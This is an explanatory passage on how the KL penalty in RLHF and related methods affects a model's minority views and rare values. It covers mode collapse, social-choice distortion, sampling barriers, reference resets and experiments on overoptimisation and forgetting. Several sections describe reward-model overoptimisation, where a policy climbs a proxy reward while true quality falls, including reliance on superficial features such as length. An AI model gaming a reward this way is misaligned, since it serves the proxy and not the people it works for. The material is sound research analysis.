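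The discussion so far has assumed that the trained model can reach the optimum exactly. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) considers what happens when it can't. With a reward of 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest, the optimum at very small β resembles the target for the chatbot that must never swear. The acceptable responses keep their relative odds, which seems ideal for minority views, but a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. The objective then ranks the imperfect substitutes that the network can represent.

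His toy example has three acceptable outputs, which should have shares of 20, 44 and 36 per cent. One candidate model keeps those proportions almost perfectly but gives an unacceptable output 7 per cent of the time. Another gives an unacceptable output only 2 per cent of the time, but it gives a single acceptable output 88 per cent of the time. In this example, the second model scores higher at any β below about 0.064, because lowering β reduces the penalty for distorting the proportions but not the reward for avoiding unacceptable outputs. If the outputs are opinions, a model that repeats one safe answer can therefore score higher than a model that voices several views in the right proportions but occasionally says something unacceptable. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) traces the same problem to the gradient, where the reward term comes to dominate as β falls, even if the target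 distribution is diverse.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe another way that minority views can lose ground during training. In their simplified model, the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate p₁a₁ − p₂a₂, where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average reward. If two equally rewarded views have shares of 60 and 30 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent of responses score one point lower, then a is 0.1 for both views and the rate is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03. The more common view therefore extends its lead even though both views earn the same reward. A KL penalty pushes the ratio back towards the reference model's, but only weakly when β is small.

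Several remedies have been proposed, each with a different target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues rescale rewards so that every high-reward region gets substantial probability, which improved diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which in theory leads to shares proportional to reward. Two equally rewarded views would then get equal shares, even if one had nine times as many adherents among the raters or in the corpus. Equal shares make sense for a chemist who wants varied candidate molecules, but they are much harder to defend for opinions. *MaD-RL* (2026) instead trains towards a target distribution supplied by the developer, by counting how often each outcome occurs in the model's samples. Counting outcomes also avoids the problem with response length, but someone has to decide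 the target shares.

### Average utility as the standard

Alignment methods can also be judged by how well off they make people on average. This is a common standard in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies it to RLHF. In the paper's model, each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over populations of users. A distortion of 1 means the method achieves the best possible average utility for every population.

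The method sees only comparisons. A user prefers response x to y with probability σ(s·(u(x) − u(y))), where u is that user's utility and s measures how reliably people choose what suits them better. (The paper writes β for s, which has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty.)

Comparisons can mislead. Suppose 60 per cent of users get a utility of 0.1 from response A and nothing from B, while 40 per cent get 1 from B and nothing from A. On average, B is worth 0.4 and A only 0.06. At s = 5, the first group chooses almost at random, so B wins 62 per cent of comparisons. At s = 50, even slight preferences decide nearly every choice, and A wins 60 per cent. A method that relies on those comparisons picks A, though it is worth less than a sixth as much as B. As people choose more reliably, their choices reveal less about how much they care, so a minority with a lot at stake loses to an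 almost indifferent majority.

Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about s/2 on some population. Without a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion is at least about s and at most on the order of s². With a limit on the KL divergence from the reference model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in s, and it can be unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently. DPO does equally badly in their analysis. Nash learning from human feedback keeps distortion at about s/2 with or without the limit. This method looks for a distribution of responses that no other distribution within the limit would beat in head-to-head comparisons.

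*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original paper, considerably narrows the exponential result, which seems damning for the KL penalty. It studies RLHF with clipped rewards and traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution that produced the responses in the preference data and the reference model. In a representative regime, the distortion is about s·B up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities. When the distributions are identical, the distortion is of order s, the best possible up to a constant.

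A plausible reason is that no single score can fit users who disagree, so the fitted scores depend on which responses people compared. Scores fitted to one mix of responses can therefore be unreliable for another. In the standard pipeline, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, the SFT model generates the compared responses and also serves as the reference, so the mismatch should be small. It is a greater concern for developers who reuse preference data collected from other models.

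Both papers measure averages, which can hide a badly served group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) considers guarantees for groups. Distortion also excludes, by definition, any utility lost to the KL limit itself, because Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best model within that limit. Suppose every user gets a utility of 1 from a response that the reference model gives 10 per cent of the time, and 0 from the alternative. Under a limit of 0.1 nats, a model can give the good response at most about 26 per cent of the time. A method that reaches 26 per cent has a perfect distortion of 1, although users get only about a quarter of the utility they could have had without the limit.

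### Do the corpus authors get a vote?

One objection to the KL penalty is that it gives the people who wrote the pretraining corpus an unacknowledged influence on contested questions. The arithmetic supports this objection and can be used to measure the influence. Suppose the reference model inherits odds of 9 to 1 against a view from the corpus. For the view to appear in half of the trained model's responses, 90 per cent of raters must prefer it at β = 1, 75 per cent at β = 0.5, and about 55 per cent at β = 0.1.

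The KL penalty is only loosely a vote by the people who wrote the pretraining corpus, because nobody asked them about the question at hand and supervised fine-tuning may already have overridden the preferences in their text.

Defenders of the penalty can answer that it was never meant to match opinion shares, and developers' stated reasons for adopting it support this. Even Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. Matching seems an odd goal for an assistant even on those prompts, because each user gets one answer. Someone who hears that eating meat is wrong gains nothing from the fact that other users heard the opposite. A response that explains both positions might suit most people, and a model could reasonably give it nearly 100 per cent of the time. Matching makes more sense when somebody uses a model to find out what people think, as in Xiao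 and colleagues' example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat one.

This answer rebuts the charge that the penalty fails to represent people, since the penalty was not designed to represent them. But it doesn't show that the vote is harmless. In the 26 per cent example, which doesn't involve opinion shares, all users would be better off with a response that the reference model rarely gives.

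Removing the corpus's influence has its own problems. Replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution produced gibberish, and with no penalty, the model always gives the answer that a 51 per cent majority of raters prefers. The raters may also be a much narrower group than the people who wrote the corpus, as with the few dozen contractors who rated InstructGPT's outputs, and none of these theorems shows which group should have more influence on what a model says about meat. A developer could instead fine-tune the reference model before applying the penalty, changing its probabilities on contested questions while keeping the grammar it learned from the corpus.

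## What it takes in theory to reach a rare value

The rare views considered so far started at 1 per cent or more of the reference model's responses. Many values must be much rarer than that. For example, a reference model might say in only one in a million responses about farming that killing an insect is as wrong as killing a cow. Training could fail to make this view common because the reference model gives it zero probability, because the KL penalty outweighs the reward, or because the training run never produces an example to reward. These obstacles differ in size and remedy, and only the penalty depends on β.

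### Zero probability

At the KL-regularised optimum, a response that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Language models, however, compute probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total, so every token with a finite score has a positive probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite completion the generation rules permit therefore has some probability. Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that support in the strict sense, the set of responses with nonzero probability, is too weak a notion to be useful. They prefer "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of samples, optimisation and divergence.

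The generation rules can bring exact zeros back, though. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens, for instance from the smallest set that covers 95 per cent of the probability. If the view about insects depends on a "yes" with a probability of one in a million, such a sampler never produces it, so training on that sampler's output can never reward it. Lowering the temperature makes rare tokens rarer but still possible. At a temperature of 0.7, the less likely of two options drops from one in a million to about one in 370 million. Developers can avoid both effects by changing the sampler's settings, without changing the network.

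### The price of the penalty

Let p be the base rate of the view, and suppose that every response expressing it earns Δ more reward than any other response. Under the closed form, its final share q satisfies

q/(1 − q) = [ p/(1 − p) ] · exp(Δ/β).

For the view to reach one half, the left side must equal 1, which requires

Δ/β = log( (1 − p)/p ).

At p = 0.000001 this is log 999,999, or about 13.8. Reaching 99 per cent takes another log 99, about 4.6, for a total of 18.4.

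Li and Liu write the same relation as a sum, in which the final log-odds equal the reference log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β (Δ/β). Because the addition is on a logarithmic scale, the view's share stays small for most of the increase in Δ/β. It is 0.015 per cent when Δ/β is 5 and 2.2 per cent when it is 10, and it passes one half before Δ/β reaches 14. They note that this can look like a new behaviour appearing suddenly. Extreme rarity is also easier to overcome than it sounds, since a view a thousand times rarer needs only 6.9 more units of Δ/β to reach the same share.

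Because reward gaps correspond to raters' odds, the price translates into a share of raters.

| β | Reward advantage needed for a 50% share | Raters who must prefer the view, for a 50% share | Raters who must prefer it, for a 99% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 99.9999% | 99.999999% |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 80% | 86% |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 67% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 53% | 55% |

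At β = 1, the majority of raters needed to reach a rare value is prohibitively large. At β = 0.1 it is still large, but some dispositions that are rare in text could plausibly win it. People seldom publish a page just to say they don't know the answer to a question, but four in five raters might well prefer an assistant that admits when it doesn't know. The view about insects would probably not win over that many raters. If fewer than half prefer it, no value of β will make it more common.

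The price can also be stated as a divergence. Split the responses into those that express the view and those that don't. The KL divergence of the trained model from the reference then separates into

q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) + q·KL_in + (1 − q)·KL_out,

where KL_in and KL_out measure how much training has rearranged the responses within each group. Neither can be negative, and both are zero if the model keeps the reference proportions inside the groups. The first two terms are therefore the least divergence at which any model can give the view probability q. For one half, they come to

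0.5·log(500,000) + 0.5·log(0.5) = 6.56 − 0.35 = 6.2 nats,

and for 99 per cent to

0.99·log(990,000) + 0.01·log(0.01) = 13.67 − 0.05 = 13.6 nats.

(Both sums leave out 1 − p, which is almost exactly 1.) Developers have allowed divergences of this size. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 10 nats when training a model to write cheerful text, which would be enough to raise a one-in-a-million disposition to about 76 per cent if training changed nothing else. Divergences from independent changes add up, so any other such change would leave less for this one.

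A training run that never finds the view would look almost as successful as one that brings it to the optimum. When Δ/β is 13.8, raising the view's probability to one half increases the average reward by 6.9β and the penalty by 6.2β, for a net gain of 0.69β. At β = 0.1, that is 0.07 points of reward.

### Sampling the behaviour at all

On-policy training can reward only what the model produces. The chance that n independent samples all miss a behaviour with base rate p is (1 − p)^n. A run of 10,000 updates with 64 responses each draws 640,000 samples. If the base rate is one in a million on every prompt, the run has a 53 per cent chance of never producing the behaviour. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once requires about three million samples.

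β does not appear in this calculation. A developer who removes the KL penalty altogether still faces the same 53 per cent, so a model's failure to acquire a rare value is not, by itself, evidence that the penalty held it back. Nor does a failure to observe a behaviour show that the model lacks it. Zero sightings in 640,000 samples are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any base rate up to about 4.7 in a million.

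The same difficulty appears in the gradient. If the view is a two-way choice with log-odds θ, its probability q is 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The derivative of the average reward, qΔ, with respect to θ is q(1 − q)Δ, which at the start is about a millionth of Δ. If the model trains on a written example of the view, the derivative of log q is 1 − q, which is almost exactly 1. The gradient from the example is therefore about a million times the average gradient from the reward when Δ is 1. In an actual run, the reward would produce no update toward the view for long stretches and, with luck, an occasional large one.

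### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove formal versions of this intuition. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct response, a sequence of N tokens with k options for each. The model is linear, meaning training adjusts only a final layer of weights on top of fixed features. They also assume that some setting of those weights scores each correct next token above every alternative by a margin of at least γ when the earlier tokens are correct. The reward is 1 if the whole response is correct and 0 otherwise, and there is no KL penalty.

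Suppose the model that supplies the samples produces the correct response to a prompt with probability at least α. The number of updates needed to bring the expected error on such prompts down to ε then grows as

1/(α·γ²·ε),

apart from logarithmic factors and the proportion of prompts that meet the condition. The model learns only when a reward arrives, which happens about once in 1/α attempts, so halving α doubles the cost. If the learner may try many responses to one prompt before moving on, the number of responses it must have scored grows more slowly, as (1/α + 1/ε)/γ².

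Where the base model does no better than guessing, the training required grows exponentially with the length of the response, because a uniform guess is right with probability k^(−N) and 1/α becomes k^N. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call such prompts "off-support", although the correct response still has nonzero probability. They measure the barrier with the likelihood quantile, which is the likelihood of the correct response at the edge of the worst fraction ε of prompts. If a base model gives the correct response at least 1 per cent of the time on 95 per cent of prompts and guesses on the rest, reducing the overall error to 10 per cent is feasible because the learner can ignore the prompts on which the model guesses. Reducing it to 1 per cent is infeasible for long responses because the learner must get most of those prompts right.

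They also prove that, in the worst case, no learner with access to the base model and these all-or-nothing rewards can do much better. A better pretraining algorithm wouldn't generally help either, because once there are enough labelled examples to lift the likelihood quantile above guessing, ordinary supervised training can nearly solve the task directly.

Rewarding each step shortens the search. If the learner finds out after every token whether the response is correct so far, it needs to discover only one token at a time, and the worst case falls from about k^N scored attempts to about N·k. In a synthetic test, N was 128 and k was 32, so k^N was roughly 10 to the power 192 and N·k was 4,096. Four of the 32 clusters of prompts began with a likelihood below one in a trillion. Rewarding whole responses raised the likelihood for none of the four, whereas rewarding each step raised their average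 likelihood.

A behaviour with a base rate of one in a million can be made up of choices that are each common. For example, a learner that makes each of twenty two-way choices correctly half the time will get all twenty right about once in a million attempts. If only the complete sequence earns a reward, the learner needs about a million tries to see one. If each correct choice earns a reward, it needs about forty tries at most, because no single choice is rare.

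### Coverage, with and without a penalty

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies the penalised objective. Its central quantity is the coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the KL-regularised optimum raises the probability of any response above its reference probability. Raising the view about insects from its base rate of one in a million to one half gives a coefficient of 500,000.

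Their lower bound says that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework that uses a reasonable number of reward labels must draw on the order of as many samples as the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the largest possible reward. The proof uses a problem with one good response hidden in a single prompt's possible responses. An algorithm can search through settings of the model, which takes time exponential in the number of features, or keep sampling from the reference until it finds the hidden response. Clever exploration can keep the number of reward labels small even when coverage is poor, but it still requires this computation.

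*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) presents exp(R_max/β) as the amount of brute-force search a learner needs when its base model lacks coverage. Foster and colleagues instead treat it as a ceiling, because the optimum can never multiply a response's probability by more than exp(R_max/β). With R_max at 1 and β at 0.1, the ceiling is about 22,000, so a view that starts at one in a million can reach at most 2.2 per cent. A strong penalty thus reduces the worst-case number of samples needed only because the target contains so little of the rare value. Foster and colleagues also find a way to avoid needing coverage of whole responses, similar to the one through step-by-step rewards. Under an extra assumption about how the optimum can be represented, exploring from partial responses requires coverage only of each next token.

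Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trace coverage back to pretraining in *The Coverage Principle*. They consider best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its success depends on what share of the data distribution consists of responses that the model makes at least N times less probable than they were in the data. They prove that next-token prediction tends to keep this share small, even where the average loss is a poor guide to it.

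Chen and colleagues' guarantee is an average, so it may not protect rare views. They calculate that if the data contain a correct response 10 per cent of the time, a coverage failure of size ε in the pretrained model becomes an error of 10ε on the task. For a response that makes up a millionth of the data, the same argument multiplies the failure by a million. They also give the example of a two-outcome model whose rare outcome may never occur in the training sample. With a million draws and a probability of one in a million, the outcome is absent 37 per cent of the time, and the best-fitting model then assigns it zero probability. This would barely change a coverage measure, since only a millionth of the distribution is missing. A softmax network would still give the view some probability by generalising from related text, but the guarantee doesn't determine how much.

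### Correct answers and values

These theorems concern correct answers, which are often long. Most of the differences between a value and a correct answer make the value easier to reach. A value can be expressed through many different token sequences, and its base rate is the sum of their probabilities. It can also show in a single word, such as "yes" or "B", where the exponential term in the theorem is just the number of options.

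Partial reward also helps, and a reward model's graded scores can supply it. Suppose one answer in a hundred says that insects might suffer, and raters slightly prefer it to the usual answer. Once training has made that answer common, one in a hundred of the new answers might go further and say that killing insects is wrong, and one in a hundred of those might say it is as wrong as killing cattle. The combined probability of the three steps is one in a million, but a model rewarded at each step can expect to find them with about 300 samples, plus the training needed to make each step common before the next. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that partial credit can sometimes teach behaviours that an all-or-nothing reward fails to teach.

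However, raters who would respect a fully argued case for insects may find the halfway position muddled and score it below the ordinary answer, in which case the graded reward would move the model away from the value. The Δ is also doubtful for such a rare view, because reward models score unfamiliar responses unreliably.

Consistency is harder to reach. One answer in favour of insects isn't much of a value, and many people would want the same concern across a long series of decisions. An agent that plans a farm's work over twenty steps, and earns its reward only if it spares the insects at every step, faces the same problem as in the twenty-choice example. The exponential results are therefore a poor guide to opinions in short chat answers, but a better guide to commitments that show only over long tasks. The difficulty depends more on how the reward arrives than on whether the behaviour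 counts as a value or a skill.

### Rare in the corpus, common in context

A base rate of one in a million also says nothing about where the millionth is. Over a range of contexts c,

p = Σ P(c)·P(view | c).

The view about insects might appear in one text in a million either because everyone entertains it very occasionally or because a movement that wrote one text in 100,000 expresses it in a tenth of its texts. A base model asked a plain question will express the view at the same rate in both cases. In the second case, however, a prompt that reads like the movement's newsletter will raise that rate to about 10 per cent if the model recognises the context.

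Given that prompt, the view reaches a probability of one half with a Δ/β of 2.2 instead of 13.8 and a KL divergence of 0.51 nats instead of 6.2. A sample of ten responses will contain one example on average. Rarity in the corpus as a whole then doesn't prevent training from reaching the value in that context. The remaining difficulty is getting the model to express the value when nobody has evoked it.

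The choice of training prompts matters for the same reason. If the view appears 1 per cent of the time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, 640,000 samples spread evenly over all prompts would contain 0.64 examples on average. The same number drawn only from the favourable prompts would contain about 6,400. The closed form can't predict whether the change from training on those prompts carries over to others.

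Context can also make a common value rare. Cruelty, boasting and partisan anger are common on the internet, but a reference model trained on polite demonstrations may show them in only one in a million answers to an ordinary question.

### Demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning normally has no KL penalty, and the model doesn't have to find the responses by sampling. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu treat supervised training as the special case in which the sampler always produces the correct response. In that case α is 1, and the bound no longer depends on the base model's likelihood. With a suitable learning rate, the error falls roughly as 1/(γ²·T) with the number of examples T, however improbable the correct responses were at first.

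If a tenth of the demonstrations on relevant prompts express the view about insects, the loss is lowest when the model expresses it a tenth of the time. If that model becomes the reference for later reinforcement learning, the reward advantage needed to raise the rate to one half falls from 13.8β to 2.2β. Li and Liu stress that the demonstrations limit what fine-tuning can do. If none of them shows the behaviour, the loss does not lead the model to discover it. How far fine-tuning changes values in practice is an empirical question.

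### Prompting, then training on the result

A prompt can often produce demonstrations when nobody wants to write them. The developer adds an instruction or a persona that evokes the value, samples responses, discards the bad ones, and trains the model to produce the good ones without the added text. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) follows this pattern for tasks with checkable outcomes. The instructions are meant to address the sampling problem, since reinforcement learning needs the model to produce good attempts with non-negligible probability.

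In the insect example, the added text raises the view from one in a million to one in ten, a shift of 11.6 in the log-odds. That does the work of a reward advantage of 11.6β. A developer who wants to keep a KL penalty can measure it from the prompted reference, π_ref(y | c, x), while training the model on the plain prompt x. The optimum is then

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y | c, x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ),

and the price of the value is 2.2β even though the finished model sees no special prompt.

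The added text also evokes its other associations. If the movement's newsletters are also shrill or credulous about medicine, those traits will appear in the samples, and a filter that checks only for concern about insects will not remove them. The method also fails for values that no prompt evokes.

### Preference pairs from elsewhere

DPO can train on responses that the model would never have sampled. When a training pair sets a rare view against a common one, the pull on the log-odds between them is β/2 at the start of training. This pull does not shrink with p, so the sampling problem disappears as long as someone supplies a response that expresses the rare view.

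Rarity remains an obstacle in DPO if the labels reflect divided raters. For a response that starts at million-to-one odds against another to reach even odds, the bracketed difference in the DPO loss must reach 13.8. At β = 0.1, the loss settles there only if about 80 per cent of raters prefer the rare response, as in RLHF. If the labels are unanimous, the reference stops restraining DPO and rarity is no longer an obstacle.

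Raheja and Pochhi report a theoretical result that appears to favour on-policy training. Methods that learn from a fixed set of pairs need data covering the responses of every policy they might end up with, whereas on-policy methods need to cover only those of the best policy. A fixed dataset gives no signal about good responses it leaves out, while a model that generates its own data may produce them by chance. It will seldom produce a response with a probability of one in a million, so a person who can write that response has the advantage. Even then, as Raheja and Pochhi warn, DPO's implicit reward is badly calibrated where the reference probability is very small. DPO also controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so the rare response may gain 13.8 nats relative to the other while most of the probability goes to a third.

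### Resetting the reference

The price of 13.8β applies to a single reference. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference, and trains again with the same reward and the same β. The first round gives

π_1(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

With π_1 in the place of the reference, the second round gives

π_2(y) ∝ π_1(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( 2r(y)/β ),

and after k exact rounds

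π_k(y) = π_0(y) · exp( k·r(y)/β ) / Z_k,

where Z_k again makes the probabilities sum to one. This is exactly the optimum of one round with β divided by k. A view that starts at one in a million, with a reward advantage of only 2β, progresses as follows.

| Exact rounds | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 14% |
| 7 | 55% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

Each round in this sequence moves the model at most 0.5 nats from its current reference, but after seven rounds the model is 6.9 nats from the original. A developer who reports only the divergence from the latest reference could truthfully give a small number for a model that is far from the original. Wu and colleagues describe ProRL, a long-running recipe for reasoning models that periodically resets its reference.

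If the reference stays fixed, a second round of exact optimization with the same reward changes nothing, because the optimum is the same. Under GRPO, however, the effective reward changes as the model improves, because this reinforcement learning algorithm scores each response against others to the same prompt and divides the scores by their spread. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that with a fixed reference and rewards of 0 or 1, the probability of success under GRPO follows a recursion that converges, under mild assumptions, to a fixed point above the reference model's success rate.

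Dividing by the spread also gives a rare success a higher score. If one response in a group of 64 succeeds, its score exceeds the others' by about 8.1. At β = 0.1 that is 81 times β, well above the 13.8 times β needed to offset the KL penalty for a one-in-a-million behaviour. But groups with no success contribute nothing, so under GRPO the main obstacle for such a rare behaviour is sampling it in the first place.

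Resets don't solve the sampling problem either. The table assumes that each round reaches its exact optimum, but in the early rounds the view is still so rare that a real run would probably never sample it, and the first seven-fold increase would not happen. Resets also compound errors in the reward, so ten rounds at β = 0.1 are as sensitive to them as one round at β = 0.01. Views that earn equal reward keep their original odds relative to each other through any number of exact rounds, so resets can make a rare value common only if it earns more reward than the alternatives.

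## Experiments that vary or remove the penalty

If the KL penalty is what preserves a model's starting dispositions, then a model trained without it should move further from the reference model and lose more of those dispositions. Hardly any experiments test this directly on values. Most measure reward or skill, but they do show how much of a model's closeness to its starting point comes from the penalty and how much from other factors.

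### True reward at a given distance

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known test. It studied how the real quality of responses changes when a model optimises an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so the team used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised SFT versions of GPT-3 against a proxy and tracked the gold score as the model moved away from its starting point.

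Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the weight on the penalty.) The gold score rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Best-of-n sampling against the proxy gave a similar curve with d in place of log d. Gao and colleagues had fitted that curve on up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

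None of those reinforcement learning runs had a KL penalty. The team varied the penalty in a separate set of runs, where the trained model and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same regardless of the penalty's size. A penalty only made the run settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping it early would.

The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance, as theory predicts, but it didn't raise the gold score.

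Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO itself limits how far each update moves the model from its own recent version, which indirectly slows its drift from its starting point. The runs "without a penalty" were therefore still partly restrained, and the team could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty.

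For a developer worried only about an unreliable reward model, this is a good argument that stopping early works as well as a penalty. It is weaker evidence about values, because the gold score is a single average. Two models can have the same score at the same distance even if one has dropped a minority view that the other kept.

Later work has mostly refined the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. So having the reference model inside the loss doesn't prevent overoptimisation. The same paper reports that models with a smaller KL budget relied more heavily on simple features such as length. A tight KL limit restricts how much a model changes, but the changes may still be unwanted.

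Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large the KL budget should be. In their mathematical model, rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and raters supply M comparisons. The gain in true reward from a divergence of at most K nats is then no more than

σ · √( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p at one in a thousand, the second term in the braces is 6.4. Once K exceeds that figure, a larger budget no longer raises the bound, because the raters haven't supplied enough information to make use of it. Ten times as many comparisons would add only about 2.3 nats.

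To test the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, Aouad and colleagues labelled pairs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, varying M from 600 to 300,000. They applied the closed form for the KL-regularised optimum to pools of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, and also tried best-of-n. The highest true reward grew roughly with √(log M), but log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form remains uncertain. They trained no model with reinforcement learning. Their bound applies to any method that keeps the KL divergence within K nats, so it supports limiting the divergence but doesn't favour a penalty over early stopping.

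### Small penalties and training collapse

Lambert says the KL penalty now plays a smaller role because RLVR has no learned reward model to overoptimise. Developers who still consider a penalty often do so because long runs can collapse, with reward suddenly falling.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks in a computer's command line, and their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. The instability was worse when tasks took more than ten turns, and it didn't appear in pilot runs with fewer than five. They traced part of it to small numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model on them. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set the penalty's weight, β, to zero. They stabilised training in other ways, such as using higher numerical precision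 in the model's last layer and 32 attempts per prompt instead of 8. The 9-billion-parameter model solved 33 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training, up from 21 per cent before.

The paper compares training with and without the penalty in one sentence and gives no numbers, so readers can't tell how much the penalty reduced reward. On other tasks, removing the penalty has hurt training. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a β of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent this.

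A penalty with β = 0.0001 could hardly hold a model's values in place. At that setting, a reward advantage of only 0.0014 points is enough to raise a disposition from one in a million responses to half of them, and a correct answer typically earns a whole point. The penalty can stabilize training even though almost any consistent reward would outweigh it. In theory, it would still preserve the original odds between responses with exactly equal rewards, but few real pairs would have rewards even within 0.0014 points of each other.

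### Staying close without a penalty

The strongest evidence that something other than the penalty preserves what a model learned earlier comes from *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), who trained models on new tasks and measured how much of their earlier ability the models lost (catastrophic forgetting). Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, learned mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. A robot-control model learned to pick up a can in simulation.

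For each task, they compared SFT with GRPO on the same prompts. GRPO used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Since the trade-off between learning and forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each could reach. They tested the language models for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, programming, instruction-following and resistance to popular misconceptions.

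Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss of earlier skills. SFT reached similar performance on the new task only with a large loss of those skills. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues studied what drives forgetting with a toy problem small enough that they could train a network on it to completion many times. The network receives a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so "2" is a correct answer to a picture of a 4. As with most questions for a language model, many distributions over answers are equally correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that ability it lost.

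In the toy problem, a quadratic function of the KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The points for SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. Changes in the network's weights were much worse predictors, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models, KL divergence gave an R² of 0.71, a weaker but still substantial relationship. Lambert quotes the 0.96 without saying that it comes from the toy problem.

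This divergence, KL(π₀ || π), has the original model first, the reverse of the order in the KL penalty. In the toy problem, the penalty's order predicted forgetting nearly as well, at 0.93.

Two further tests suggest that the distribution a model ends up with matters more than the algorithm. In the first, the researchers found the perfectly correct labelling of the digits closest to the original network and used SFT to train on it. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. In the second, SFT on answers generated by a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off.

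Reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own samples. It also differs from SFT in pushing down bad samples, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately on the chemistry questions. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an offline method that also pushed down wrong answers behaved like SFT. Training on the model's own samples shifts probability among responses it already gives, whereas SFT pulls it towards responses someone else wrote, however unusual they are for it.

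Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, on-policy training with no KL penalty reaches the closest distribution to the original model that is always correct and that the model can represent. Closeness here is measured by KL divergence, with the trained model as the first argument. Suppose the original model answers correctly with probability s. Of all the distributions that are always correct, the closest removes the wrong answers and rescales the rest. Its divergence from the original is log(1/s), or 1.4 nats if a quarter of the original model's answers are correct. If the model can represent this distribution exactly, two correct answers that express different views keep their original odds relative to each other.

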